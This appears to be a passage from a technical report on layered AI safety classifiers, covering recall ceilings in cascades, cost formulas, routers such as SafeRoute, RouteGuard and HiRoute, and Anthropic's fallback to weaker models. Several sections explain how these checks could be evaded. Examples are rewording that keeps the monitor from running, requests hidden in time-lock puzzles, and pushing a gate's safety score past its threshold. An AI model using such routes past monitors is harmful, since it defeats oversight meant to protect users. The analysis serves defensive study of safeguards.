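If the monitor would also have missed all 40 of the classifier's misses, 162 inputs get through and the combined recall is 0.838. If it would have missed none of them, 202 get through and the recall is 0.798. If the misses are independent, both would miss about six of the same inputs, and the recall is 0.960 × 0.838, or 0.804. In general, the combined recall lies between *r*₁ + *r*₂ − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) and the smaller of the two recalls, with both measured over all harmful inputs.

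In a serial system, an attack gets through if either stage misses it, so it is better for the two stages to miss the same inputs. The usual advice to combine checks with different weaknesses applies to parallel checks, where only shared misses get through. Anthropic's design needs some overlap, because the probe first has to escalate the attacks that the classifier would recognise, and some difference, because the probe's different mistakes are useful once the two scores are averaged. For the earlier cascade, Cunningham and colleagues set the first stage's threshold low enough to flag the "vast majority" of their internal red-teaming examples.

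OpenAI's figures don't justify any of these totals, because the 0.960 is for biology content in general and the 0.838 is for a deliberately hard set. In a note under its results, OpenAI says it emphasizes recall for the sake of "catching as many dangerous interactions as possible". That reason fits the reasoning monitor but not the classifier, which was never tested on whether content was dangerous.

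Part of the hard set consisted of successful jailbreaks that an earlier version of the monitor had missed. If OpenAI collected those from the running system, the topic classifier must have escalated them, because the monitor sees only what the classifier escalates. A test set built that way leaves out the harmful requests that the classifier failed to escalate. It can still be a good test of the monitor, but it doesn't show how much the classifier limits the pair's recall. To estimate that recall, OpenAI would need to run the classifier on a representative set of harmful requests, including disguised ones, and then run the monitor on whatever the classifier escalated.

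### If disguise lowers first-stage recall

The table shows what would happen if disguises lowered the classifier's recall on harmful requests to 0.70, a figure chosen for illustration, while the monitor's recall on all harmful inputs stayed at 0.838.

| | First-stage recall 0.960 | First-stage recall 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| No shared misses | 0.798 | 0.538 |
| Unrelated misses | 0.804 | 0.587 |
| Greatest possible overlap | 0.838 | 0.700 |
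| Perfect second stage | 0.960 | 0.700 |

If the misses were unrelated, the system would let through 413 of 1,000 harmful requests instead of 196. With a perfect monitor, it would still let through 300.

Overall recall is the product of the two stages' recalls, so a gain in one stage's recall raises the total by that gain multiplied by the other stage's recall. With recalls of 0.70 for the first stage and 0.838 for the monitor, an extra percentage point for the first stage adds about 0.84 points overall, while an extra point for the monitor adds 0.70. Improving the weaker stage is usually better, unless it is much harder to do.

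A fall of this size is plausible. For their automated red-teaming attacks, Kramár and colleagues had a language model disguise the short harmful requests, and they checked automatically that the replies were still harmful. The probe's recall fell from 91% on the original requests to 58% on the disguised ones, while Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell from 91% to 79%.

Both classifiers received the same inputs here, so the bounds apply. If Flash checked only the inputs that the probe flagged at its ordinary threshold, the pair would catch 83% to 91% of the original requests but only 37% to 58% of the disguised ones. Flash alone would catch more of the disguised requests than the pair, even if the two overlapped as much as possible in what they caught. Kramár and colleagues' cascade uses a separate, lower threshold for sending inputs to Flash, so its upper bound for disguised requests is probably higher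 than 58%.

### The price of a higher ceiling

Lowering the first stage's threshold raises the ceiling on what later safeguards can catch, but it also raises the escalation rate *e*. This increases the average cost per input, *a* + *e* × *b*, where *a* and *b* are the costs of the first and second stages. If escalated inputs are unusually long, *b* has to be the average cost for those inputs, not for all traffic.

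The escalation rate combines the two groups the first stage flags:

*e* = *h* × *r*₁ + (1 − *h*) × *f*₁

where *h* is the share of traffic that is harmful and *f*₁ is the first stage's false positive rate. In the chat service, harmful requests contribute 0.9 percentage points to the escalation rate of 10%, and harmless ones contribute the other 9.1. The operator is therefore paying mostly to re-examine harmless requests. Suppose that a lower threshold raised the dispatcher's recall from 90% to 97% but escalated 25% of all traffic. With a dispatcher at a hundredth of the monitor's price, the cost would rise from 11% to 26% of what universal monitoring costs, and the service could stop up to 97 harmful requests instead of 90. Escalating everything would remove the ceiling, but it would cost slightly more than having no dispatcher at all.

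A cascade is cheaper than running the second stage on every input only if the escalation rate *e* is below 1 − *a*/*b*, where *a* and *b* are the costs per input of the first and second stages. A more expensive first stage therefore lowers the escalation rate at which the saving disappears. In Anthropic's first cascade, the first stage cost about a third as much as the second, so the system would have stopped saving money at an escalation rate of about 67%. The actual rate was about 10%. At that rate, the first stage should account for about 77% of the total cost, which matches the share Cunningham and colleagues report.

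The formula matches the overall saving less closely. The new second-stage classifier used a third as much compute as the old one, and the cascade should have reduced that by a further factor of 2.3, for a total reduction of 6.9 times compared with the single exchange classifier. The reported reduction is 5.4 times. Rounding in the inputs may account for some of the gap, and the real system may also use compute that the formula leaves out.

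### Why robust parts need not make a robust cascade

The product rule treats each stage's recall as fixed, but an attacker can change the input, and a small change may alter both which classifier answers and what it answers. Mangal, Wang and colleagues (2022) show in *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers* that this can undo a mathematical guarantee.

Some image classifiers can issue a certificate with an answer, which is a proof that changing the image by less than a fixed amount would not alter that answer. A cascade tries several of these classifiers in a set order and returns the first answer that has a certificate. If none has one, it returns the last classifier's answer. Earlier work treated the chosen classifier's certificate as a guarantee for the whole cascade.

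A cascade can certify different answers for two nearly identical pictures of a handwritten digit, even if neither of its classifiers breaks its guarantee. For example, the first classifier may be unable to certify its answer on picture A, so the cascade moves on to the second, which labels the picture "4" with a certificate. On picture B, the first classifier gives the label "9" with a certificate, and the cascade stops there. Each classifier is consistent across the two pictures. The first labels both "9", though it certifies only its answer on B, and the second would label both "4", but the cascade doesn't run it on B.

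Mangal and colleagues then attacked existing cascades of two to seven classifiers, with full access to the models. In one test on handwritten digits, the cascade gave correct, certified answers for 96.3% of images. The attack found a nearby image that changed the answer in 88.7% of those cases, which left the cascade correct under attack on only 11.2% of the test set. The best single classifier in the cascade gave correct answers with valid certificates for 95.5%. On small colour photographs, the attack succeeded in only 3–18% of cases.

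According to the paper's introduction, the accuracy of cascades under attack is "almost always" lower than the guaranteed accuracy of their best single member. This was true in seven of the paper's 15 settings, and all seven involved digits. In the other eight, the cascade's accuracy stayed above the guaranteed level, although a stronger attack might have changed that.

Mangal and colleagues also propose a voting system that keeps the guarantee. It certifies an answer only if the certified votes for it outnumber all the uncertified votes plus the certified votes for any rival answer. The answer then stays the same even if every uncertified classifier changes its vote. But the system has to run every classifier on every image, so it no longer saves computation. In their experiments with the existing classifiers, it usually gave nearly all the weight to one classifier and did no better than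 that classifier alone.

Safety cascades differ from these. Anthropic's first stage can't clear or refuse an exchange that it escalates, and the published designs from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI don't offer certificates that the cascade could invalidate. Google's rule is the closest match because a confident probe gives the final answer, but a high or low score is not a proof. The theorem therefore doesn't show that any of these systems is weaker than its parts. It does show why testing the parts separately is not enough. Even if a monitor would detect a harmful request in every wording, rewording the request could still defeat the cascade by lowering the first stage's score so far that the monitor never runs.

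### Filters weaker than the model they guard

Training the first stage better may not always raise the limit it sets on what later safeguards can catch. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that in some cases no amount of training would help, provided that the filter has much less computing power than the model and can't see inside it.

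The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, a cryptographic message that is quick to create but slow to open. In the standard version, opening the message means squaring a number over and over, perhaps billions of times, and taking the remainder after dividing by the same large number each time. The puzzle's creator can take a shortcut because they know the two primes that multiply to give the large number. Cryptographers believe that everyone else has to do the squarings one after another, so extra processors don't help.

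Ball and colleagues show that an attacker could hide a harmful request in a prompt that reads like any other. A program that writes ordinary prompts uses random digits to choose each word. The attacker could replace those digits with a puzzle that contains the request, prepared to look random to anyone who can't open it. A model with enough time could recover the digits, open the puzzle and follow the request, but a much faster filter could not tell the prompt from an ordinary one.

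If the first stage can't tell these prompts from ordinary ones, it must escalate both at nearly the same rate. A first stage that escalates 10% of ordinary traffic would escalate about 10% of the hidden attacks. Because of the recall ceiling, the cascade could then catch no more than about 10% of those attacks, even if its second stage could solve every puzzle.

The theorem has demanding assumptions. Time-lock puzzles must exist, which most cryptographers would accept. Ordinary prompts must vary enough to conceal a puzzle, and the filter must let nearly all of them through. The model must also have far more computing power than the filter. *Lecture 18*, Marinov and Fitzgerald's (2026) notes on an MIT lecture by Gluch, limits the filter to fewer than about *t*^ε sequential steps when the model can take *t*, with ε between 0 and 1. If ε were one half and the model could take a trillion steps,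 the filter would be limited to fewer than about a million. Being a third the size of the second stage isn't enough for a first stage to meet this condition.

The most important assumption is about the model, which Ball and colleagues construct to look for puzzles and obey what it finds inside. Marinov and Fitzgerald state that the theorem does not show "that an arbitrary deployed LLM" is already open to such attacks. Ball and colleagues concede that their model may seem contrived, but reply that weaknesses which once looked artificial have led to real losses, such as the 2016 theft of more than $60 million through a flaw in Ethereum contracts. They also argue that an outside filter should work for whatever model it guards, so one counterexample is enough. That is a good objection to a promise of universal protection, but much weaker evidence about a company that trains both the model and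 the filter and can test them together.

The version published the following year, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026), adds some experiments in which two small open guard models let through many known jailbreaks, and usually more when the text was encoded. These encodings were far simpler than time-lock puzzles, and a larger guard model might well have read them. The experiments support the practical concern that a filter may fail to understand text that the main model can, but they don't test the theorem itself.

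Ball and colleagues prove that filters on the model's reply, like filters on the prompt, have a limit, even when the filter has more computing power than the model. But they prove this only for replies whose harm is itself hard to compute, such as a business plan with damaging consequences that nobody can easily foresee. They acknowledge that when harm is easy to recognise in a reply, a filter for it is easy to build, so the result doesn't rule out catching a readable set of instructions for a weapon.

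Probes read the internal activations of the model they protect, so they don't fit the theorem's description of a filter. If the model has decoded a hidden request, its activations may show signs of it, which a probe could detect without having to decode the request itself. But Google's probe reads only the activations from the user's input, so it may finish before the model has decoded anything. Anthropic's probe continues while Claude writes its reply, so it has a chance to escalate the exchange once the hidden request begins to affect the answer.

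## How are routers trained to choose between safeguards?

Cascades with fixed thresholds escalate an input to a stronger check when it looks dangerous, concerns a risky topic or gets an uncertain score. None of these conditions guarantees that the stronger check will do better. Designers can train a router to predict directly whether it will, if they have examples labelled with the right choice of safeguard. They have to construct these labels, and how they do so affects which mistakes the router makes.

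### Labelling by which guard is right

SafeRoute, the two-guard system of Lee and colleagues, gets its training labels by running both guards on examples already marked harmful or harmless. The small guard is the 1-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama Guard 3, and the large one is the 8-billion version. An example gets the label "large" only if the large guard is right and the small one is wrong, and otherwise it gets "small". In one example, a user asks for the quickest way to dispose of a body in the video game *Hitman*, and a chatbot explains. The small guard classifies this as harmful and the large one correctly classifies it as safe, so the label is "large".

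The rule sensibly saves money by skipping a second verdict that would match the first. But it labels harmful inputs that both guards miss "small", just as it does easy inputs. In the main test set, both guards missed about 73 of 282 harmful replies. The training doesn't teach the router to distinguish these from casual conversation, so an operator who also had human reviewers would need another way to find them.

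The small guard runs on every input because the router works from that guard's internal activations rather than from the text. The router takes the activations at the last token of the input, which the small guard also uses for its verdict, and passes them through a small three-layer network that returns a score between 0 and 1. If the score is above 0.5, the large guard also judges the input, and its verdict replaces the small guard's. Lee and colleagues also tried taking the activations from ModernBERT, a general-purpose text model, but the router then did well on its training examples and badly on new ones. It apparently needs information about how the small guard processed the text.

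Examples labeled "large" are rare. Only 89 of the 1,689 examples in the main test set would have this label, so a router that never chose the large guard would be right about 95% of the time but useless. To get more of these examples, Lee and colleagues had a language model write seven paraphrases of each training example and ran both guards on the paraphrases too. They also gave the network roughly equal numbers of the two labels in each round of training. This probably makes the router choose the large guard too often, because the rare label is far more common in training than in use.

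Running times give a rough estimate of how often SafeRoute sends prompts to the large guard. On prompts from WildGuardMix, a public safety dataset, the small guard took 11.0 seconds, the large one 50.8 and SafeRoute 25.2. SafeRoute therefore took 14.2 seconds longer than the small guard, or 28% of the large guard's time. The figure was 29% on two other test sets, ToxicChat and HarmBench. The share of prompts sent to the large guard is probably lower, perhaps between a fifth and a quarter, because sending it a random half of the prompts added 55% of its time.

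### How well it chooses

The table gives F1 scores for detecting harm. The confidence rule uses the large guard whenever the small guard's estimated probability of harm is between about 11% and 89%.

| Test set | Small guard | Large guard | Confidence rule | SafeRoute | Ideal router |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardMix, prompts | 0.751 | 0.768 | 0.764 | 0.785 | 0.841 |
| WildGuardMix, replies | 0.670 | 0.709 | 0.715 | 0.731 | 0.815 |
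| ToxicChat | 0.311 | 0.485 | 0.457 | 0.504 | 0.614 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 0.667 | 0.789 | 0.763 | 0.765 | 0.858 |
| XSTest | 0.844 | 0.904 | 0.892 | 0.891 | 0.932 |
| HarmBench | 0.789 | 0.846 | 0.844 | 0.850 | 0.884 |
| Average | 0.672 | 0.750 | 0.739 | 0.754 | 0.824 |

On average, SafeRoute performed as well as the large guard while taking about half as long. It closed just over half of the gap between the small guard and the ideal router. Its training data came only from WildGuardMix, so the results on the other four test sets show that the benefit extends to somewhat unfamiliar inputs. On HarmBench, which includes replies to several kinds of jailbreak, both SafeRoute and the ideal router used the large guard most often for attacks that rely on persuasion. But the jailbreaks targeted language models, and none was designed to mislead the router.

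A higher F1 score can also hide an increase in missed harmful replies. On the WildGuardMix replies, the large guard catches slightly fewer harmful examples than the small one (62% against 66%) but raises far fewer false alarms. SafeRoute inherits this trade-off. It raises about 34 false alarms, compared with about 89 for the small guard alone, but misses about five more of the 282 harmful replies. An operator who mainly wants to avoid refusing harmless requests would welcome this, but one who mainly worries about missed attacks might not. The labels give both kinds of error equal weight.

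The confidence rule does nearly as well on F1 but takes longer, 30.9 seconds on the WildGuardMix prompts. It calls the large guard on many inputs where doing so doesn't help, because the small guard's low confidence doesn't indicate whether the large one would be right. After Lee and colleagues rescaled the small guard's scores to improve its calibration, the rule called the large guard more often, and the time rose to 43.3 seconds, close to that of using the large guard on everything.

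Lee and colleagues also prove a limit on the damage that wrong choices can do:

*R* ≤ *R*(ideal) + *M* × √*p*

Here *R* is the average loss of the whole system, *R*(ideal) is the loss with an ideal router, *p* is the probability that the router chooses wrongly, and *M* measures how much the two guards' losses typically differ. If wrong choices fell from 20% to 5%, the last term would halve. The paper argues that enough training data would bring *p* towards zero. This seems optimistic, because the router receives only the small guard's internal numbers. Two inputs may produce the same numbers even though the large guard can classify only one of them correctly. Adding the large guard's internal numbers improved the choices but made the system slower than the large guard alone.

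### Widening the uncertain band

A designer who prefers a confidence rule has to set the level of uncertainty at which the lighter check escalates an input. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* tests this with a pipeline that starts with a list of text patterns, followed by a classifier that relies mainly on word and character frequencies and needs no graphics processor. If the classifier's score is within 0.15 of 0.5, the input goes on to Mamba-130M, a small neural network that does need a graphics processor.

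The width of this band hardly matters for familiar kinds of attack. Only 1.9% of inputs reached Mamba, and narrowing the band to within 0.05 of the midpoint changed F1 by 0.001. The pattern list decided 18% of inputs by itself and lowered F1 from 0.968 to 0.909, presumably because it blocked harmless prompts.

The results were much worse on attacks from five sources that the cheap classifier had not seen in training, where it missed 2,307 of 3,196 (72.2%). The paper describes all of these misses as confident mistakes that bypassed the band, but Mamba caught 397 of them, which it could do only if they had been escalated. At most 1,910 of the attacks, or about 60%, were therefore confident misses. The pipeline still caught only 40% of the attacks, while Mamba alone caught 97.5%, though Mamba's score may be inflated because its training data may have included some of the same sources. The narrower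 band lowered the pipeline's F1 on these attacks from 0.573 to 0.478.

A separate run in the appendix varied the band more widely, using prompts with altered characters. The lightweight classifiers did far worse in this run than on altered text in the main results, so its figures are useful only for comparison with one another. The miss rates below are calculated from the paper's F1 and precision.

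| Scores escalated | Decision trees: escalated | Decision trees: attacks missed | Linear classifier: escalated | Linear classifier: attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45–0.55 | 3.6% | 79% | 6.1% | 66% |
| 0.35–0.65 | 11.3% | 72% | 19.3% | 56% |
| 0.25–0.75 | 20.0% | 65% | 35.9% | 42% |
| 0.15–0.85 | 34.4% | 51% | 54.6% | 26% |

The decision-tree version of the pipeline missed half of the attacks even when it escalated over a third of inputs, because so many attacks had scores near zero.

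A trained router did not solve this problem. The study's router uses the lightweight classifier's score and five simple features, such as the length of the prompt. On familiar attacks, it did slightly better than a fixed band and escalated only 1.1% of inputs. On the altered text, it escalated 0.4% of inputs and had an F1 of 0.31, while a fixed band of 0.4 to 0.6 escalated 7.3% and had an F1 of 0.39. The router had learned from ordinary text that confident scores were usually right. SafeRoute did better on unfamiliar data, but its router has much richer information about each input, and Lee and colleagues didn't test it on text altered in this way.

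### Sending each threat to a specialist

Routers can also choose by the type of harm. In *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue that one guard struggles to learn many different safety rules at once. A rule against agents deleting emails without permission, for example, has little to do with a rule against hate speech. Their system, RouteGuard, has five specialist guards, covering agents, cybersecurity, physical harm, non-violent misconduct and social risks. The router writes a list of the specialists that should examine a conversation, and the system combines their findings. If the list is empty (the "null route"), no specialist examines the conversation and the system treats it as safe.

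Mo and colleagues built GuardZoo to train and test RouteGuard. It contains 32,460 conversations from nine existing datasets, sorted into 15 categories of harm. About half are unsafe, and 35% of those belong to more than one category. Three language models labelled 20,133 of the conversations by unanimous agreement, and people decided the labels for the other 12,327, on which the models disagreed, though the paper describes the collection as human-annotated.

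The correct route for a conversation is determined by its categories. If it involves both a cyberattack and misbehaviour by an agent, the correct route is to the specialists for those two categories, whether or not they would judge it correctly. The list of categories is therefore part of the safety design. The paper's account of which specialist covers what omits terrorism and organised crime, a category with 154 examples that have no other label. This may be a slip in the appendix, but if it isn't, the labelling rule would assign those examples to the null route, and the router would learn to treat them as safe.

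The router's quality strongly affects how well the system detects unsafe conversations. With the same five specialists, four simpler routers achieved F1 scores of 0.71 to 0.82, while RouteGuard's best router achieved 0.915. That router has 8 billion parameters and runs on every input, while each specialist has only 0.6 billion. On familiar data, the specialists add little to what one large guard can do. A single 8-billion-parameter guard trained on the same data scored 0.913, and RouteGuard was only slightly better at naming the category of harm.

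Mo and colleagues held back two sources, ToxicChat and OpenAI Moderation, to test RouteGuard on unfamiliar inputs, and its F1 fell to 0.663. The fall is partly due to the test data, which is mostly harmless conversations, so even a low false positive rate hurts precision. The single guard built on the same base model fell much further, to 0.369, but one built on Llama Guard scored 0.661. RouteGuard kept a clearer lead over the Llama Guard version in identifying categories. The test covers new sources of data but not attackers who try to get their conversations onto the null route.

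### Skipping the safety instructions

A router can limit a safeguard's side effects as well as its expense. *HiRoute* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem that permanent safety instructions can make a model refuse harmless requests and do worse at ordinary tasks. Its safeguard consists of sets of learned vectors that the system adds to the user's input, where they work like a wordless system prompt. One set applies to every risky request, and four others cover cybercrime, economic crime, privacy violations and violence. HiRoute mixes these four according to the risks it detects.

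A gate decides whether to add any of this. A small network reads the main model's internal numbers for the request and estimates *p*(safe), the probability that the request is harmless. The rule is:

- if *p*(safe) > τ, the model answers with no safety prompt at all;
- otherwise, the model answers with the shared prompt and the mixture of specific ones.

With a higher τ, the gate must be more certain before it skips the prompts. Chen and colleagues varied τ for Mistral-7B and measured how often the model gave unsafe replies to harmful requests and how often it solved school mathematics problems.

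| Threshold τ | Unsafe replies to harmful requests | Correct mathematics answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 18.0% | 50.5% |
| 0.70 | 11.5% | 50.0% |
| 0.80 | 10.0% | 50.0% |
| 0.90 | 6.5% | 48.5% |
| 0.95 | 5.0% | 48.0% |

Going from 0.50 to 0.95 cut unsafe replies from 18% to 5% and lowered the mathematics score by 2.5 percentage points, so Chen and colleagues chose 0.95. They report choosing it on data separate from the final tests, but both figures at 0.95 are identical to Mistral's final results. That may be a coincidence, or the separation may have been less strict than they describe.

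The gate seems to achieve its main purpose. In a test designed to provoke needless refusals, Mistral refused 2.5% of harmless requests with HiRoute, 1.2% when unmodified, and 40.5% with a method that always adds a defensive prompt.

HiRoute also raised the share of safe replies from 34.6% to 88.3%, averaged over three models, against attack strings that Chen and colleagues had optimised on the unprotected models. But they did not optimise any attacks against the gate itself, and they acknowledge that the result doesn't cover attackers who do. Such an attacker could try to push a request's *p*(safe) above 0.95, where HiRoute uses no safety prompts.

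### When a guard is replaced

SafeRoute's labels record which of two specific guards was right about each example. If an operator replaces one of the guards, the correct labels change, but a router already trained on the old labels stays the same.

Lee and colleagues' results show how large the change can be. They trained one router with Llama Guard as the large guard and another with Granite Guardian, an IBM model also with 8 billion parameters. The small guard stayed the same. For the 1,699 WildGuardMix prompts, the precision and recall of the ideal routers imply roughly these numbers:

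| Small guard's mistakes that the large guard would correct | Llama Guard 8B | Granite Guardian 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Missed harmful prompts | 47 | 190 |
| False alarms | 83 | 50 |

Suppose an operator trained the router with Llama Guard and then switched to Granite Guardian to catch more attacks. At most 47 of the 190 harmful prompts that Granite could rescue would have the label "large". The other 143 or more would have the label "small", and a router that followed its labels perfectly would never send them to Granite. The operator would lose most of the improvement, even though Granite catches 92% of harmful prompts when it runs on everything. A real router would send some of the 143 to Granite by mistake, but Lee and colleagues did not measure how many, because they trained a new router for each large guard.

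Replacing the small guard could be worse, because the router relies on that guard's internal numbers. A retrained guard may represent the same input quite differently, even if its verdicts barely change.

Smaller changes, such as a change in input format, can also matter. Lee and colleagues discovered that their code had formatted the small guard's input wrongly during training. When an example had no reply, the code added the reply "None", and the guard judged that instead of the user's prompt. About 70% of the training examples had no reply, and for these the router learned from labels and internal numbers that belonged to a different input from the one it would see in use. Lee and colleagues had to relabel the data, retrain every router and repeat all the experiments. Their main conclusions held, but checking the router's own code would not have revealed the fault.

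RouteGuard's labels are less fragile because they depend on the type of harm rather than the guards' mistakes. An operator could replace the cybersecurity specialist with a better one and still send it the same conversations. But the router doesn't learn to avoid a specialist that performs badly. Adding a specialist does require updating the router. Mo and colleagues trained each new specialist separately, left the others unchanged, and retrained the router on 20% of the data from all the categories so far. The system retained more of its ability to identify older categories than a single guard retrained on each new threat in turn.

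They also tested labels closer to SafeRoute's. They trained five general guards that differed only in their random starting points, and labelled each example with the combination of guards that came closest to the right answer. With a small router, these labels worked about as well as RouteGuard, but a larger router hardly improved the results. The comparison isn't entirely fair to this kind of label, because the five guards are nearly identical and luck may often decide which one is right.

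HiRoute's gate learns from requests labeled harmful or harmless, so a new safety prompt would not make the labels wrong. But the gate reads the main model's internal numbers, and Chen and colleagues trained a separate gate for each model. Recall on harmful requests ranged from 80% to 89% across the three main models. The models differed far more in how often they replied safely without safety prompts. Vicuna-7B gave safe replies to 92% of harmful test requests and Zephyr-7B to only 40%. If the operator replaced Vicuna with Zephyr, a gate with the same recall would therefore let through many more unsafe answers.

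## What happens when a flagged request is sent to a different model?

Fallback sends a flagged request to a different model, unlike HiRoute's gate, which changes the instructions that a model receives with a risky request. Anthropic made fallback a central safeguard when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. It considered the model's skills in cybersecurity and biology too dangerous to offer to everyone without restriction. If a classifier flagged a request on those subjects, an older and less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead, and the user saw a notice. Anthropic argued that a reply from Opus was "a far better experience than an outright refusal from Fable."

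### Why not simply refuse?

A refusal costs a harmless user the whole answer. A fallback costs only the difference between a better answer and a worse one, so an operator can afford to flag requests that are much less suspicious. If *p* is the probability that a request is malicious, flagging it is worthwhile when

*p* > *D* / (*D* + *H*)

where *D* is what a harmless user loses if the operator flags the request, and *H* is the harm the operator prevents if the user is malicious.

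Suppose, using invented numbers, that an answer from the strong model is worth 10 units to a harmless user and one from the weak model is worth 8. A malicious user could do 1,000 units of harm with the strong model's help and 100 with the weak model's. If refusing is the only alternative to the strong model, *D* is 10 and *H* is 1,000, so the operator should refuse whenever *p* is above about 1%. If the operator can use the weak model instead, *D* is 2 and *H* is 900, so it should switch whenever *p* is above about 0.22%.

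Refusing still makes sense for the most suspicious requests, because the weak model can do some harm too. In this example, refusal becomes the better choice once *p* is above about 7%. Anthropic leaves some of these refusals to the weaker model, whose own safeguards may also block the request.

Falling back prevents little harm when the two models are about equally dangerous. If the weak model could help with 990 units of harm instead of 100, falling back would prevent only 10 units, and it would be worthwhile only when *p* was above about 17%.

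### Where Claude's flagged requests go

Anthropic has since released several more models with fallback, including Fable 5.2 (November 2026), its most capable generally available model, and Opus 5.5, which it recommends for most everyday work. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives the rules for that model in cybersecurity and biology. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* gives the rules for the earlier Fable models, and Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* gives those for Opus. The table shows which model answers a flagged request in Claude's apps.

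| Model the user chose | Cybersecurity | Biology | Building frontier language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Not specified |
| Fable 5 and 5.1 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | An Opus model |
| Opus 5.5 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Opus 5 |
| Opus 5 | Opus 4.8 | No fallback | No fallback |

On Opus 5 and 5.5, the cybersecurity rule covers writing exploits, testing a system by breaking into it, and scanning compiled programs for flaws. Users can still ask these models to scan source code or fix security bugs. Opus 5.5's biology rule covers topics such as virology, toxicology and molecular design, but not questions about symptoms or lab results. The rule in the last column covers a few specialised tasks, such as writing low-level code for certain AI chips, and most machine-learning work doesn't trigger it.

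Anthropic gives Opus 5 no biology fallback because it is weaker than Fable 5 at long research projects that could lead to new discoveries. Opus 5.5 is stronger, so it has classifiers like Fable's. A toxicologist with a flagged question therefore gets an answer from Opus 5 whether they chose Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 or Opus 5. Flagged cybersecurity requests go to Opus 4.8 instead of Opus 5, presumably because Opus 5's own classifiers would often pass them on to Opus 4.8 anyway.

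On Opus 5 and 5.5, Anthropic blocks outright any attempt to extract the model's internal reasoning, such as a request to write out its full chain of thought. Competitors can use this text for distillation, which means training their own model to imitate Claude. A weaker Claude model would be a poor substitute because Anthropic wants to protect its reasoning too. The rule for Fable is less consistent. The help article for Fable 5 and 5.1 includes distillation among the requests that may fall back, but the developer documentation recommends no fallback model for requests to reproduce internal reasoning.

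### A switch the user did not cause

The classifiers check everything that Claude reads, including files, web search results, connected services and its memory of earlier conversations. Someone who asks for a summary of a folder of reports could trigger a switch to a different model because one report describes how a toxin works, even if their own message doesn't mention toxins. Checking everything is reasonable, since an attacker could otherwise put the dangerous part of a request in an attachment. But it makes some false alarms hard to understand, because the user may not know which document caused them.

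After a switch, the app stays on the weaker model for the rest of the conversation unless the user changes it back. Changing back may not help, because the flagged text is still in the conversation and can set off the same classifier again. Anthropic suggests editing the earlier message before retrying, which is easy if the user typed the flagged text but harder if it came from a search result.

One false alarm can therefore do more harm in a longer conversation. If a classifier wrongly flags the second message of a forty-message project, the weaker model may answer the remaining 38 as well. On the other hand, a real attacker can't get the stronger model back just by sending an innocent message next.

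Users can turn off automatic switching, but the classifiers stay on. A flagged request then pauses the conversation, and the user can edit the message or send it to a weaker model.

### The API refuses unless the developer asks for fallback

When a request is flagged, developers who use Claude through its API (the interface their software uses to call the model) get a refusal by default. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, the refusal arrives as a successful response with a code that usually names the category, such as "cyber" or "bio", so software that checks only for server errors will miss it. Developers who want another model to answer have to request fallback, either by accepting Anthropic's recommended model for each category or by listing up to three models from a permitted set.

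Developers also need to request the setting everywhere an agent calls Claude. The agent may call Claude many times in one task and start subagents that make further calls, and the setting doesn't carry over to calls made while a tool is running. If a developer configures only the main request, a subagent may stop at a refusal while the rest of the task continues.

Only a safety classifier can trigger the switch. If the strong model is overloaded, the API returns an error instead of passing the request to the weak model. If the weak model is overloaded when a flagged request needs it, the API returns the original refusal. The arrangement fails closed, but a developer who has reserved too little capacity on the weak model will get refusals instead of fallbacks at busy times.

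A classifier can also flag a request when the answer is partly written. If the developer is streaming the reply, meaning that words appear as the model produces them, the weaker model continues from the text so far, and the user keeps whatever the stronger model wrote before the flag. Without streaming, the API discards the unfinished text and the weaker model starts again. Starting again withholds more from a malicious user, because they receive nothing the stronger model wrote.

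For about an hour after the switch, the API normally sends later requests in the same conversation directly to the weaker model if they allow fallback. Anthropic presents this as a way to avoid paying for attempts that would predictably fail. It also means that the first decision determines where later requests go, usually without the stronger model receiving them.

### How often is the flag wrong?

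When Fable 5 launched, Anthropic reported that more than 95% of sessions involved no fallback. That average could hide a large burden on a few users. If 4% of sessions concerned biology or security and all of them fell back, the share without a fallback could still exceed 95%. Anthropic admitted that the safeguards were stricter than ideal and would sometimes catch harmless requests.

Biology users had the most reason to complain. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company deliberately launched the model with almost all biology requests blocked, because it judged that a missed attack could be catastrophic and that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed everyone's access by weeks or months. In August, Anthropic rewrote the rules for what the classifier should catch and retrained it. In testing, biology fallbacks fell by about 85%.

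If the new classifier still catches everything the old one was right to catch, at least 85 of every 100 earlier biology fallbacks affected requests that Anthropic is now willing to let Fable answer. Otherwise, some of the drop in fallbacks comes from missed attacks. The number of fallbacks alone can't show which is the case. Anthropic writes that the new classifier still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research (work that could serve either medicine or weapons), but gives no recall figure.

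Some of the remaining false alarms are deliberate. As a safety margin, Anthropic chooses to flag some requests that are very likely harmless but closely resemble dangerous ones. It trains its cybersecurity classifiers to distinguish four categories, from the most clearly dangerous to the most clearly benign. One of these, low-risk dual use, overlaps considerably with the safety margin. Better training can correct a classifier's mistakes, but requests in the margin will keep falling back to a different model until Anthropic decides to accept more risk.

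Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports 60% fewer false positives in cybersecurity, and later describes the result as around 60% fewer interventions per session in Claude Code. Part of the improvement comes from a policy change that lets users ask Fable 5.1 to find software vulnerabilities, though not to write exploits for them. This change would reduce interventions even if the classifier had become no more accurate.

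For biology, frontier model development and reasoning extraction, Anthropic charges for refusals that arrive before any output, but it doesn't for cybersecurity. The charge is meant to make large-scale probing of the safeguards more expensive. Anthropic explains that the charged categories had the lowest false positive rates as of September 2026. So by its own measurements, cybersecurity flags were wrong more often, although it publishes no rate for any category.

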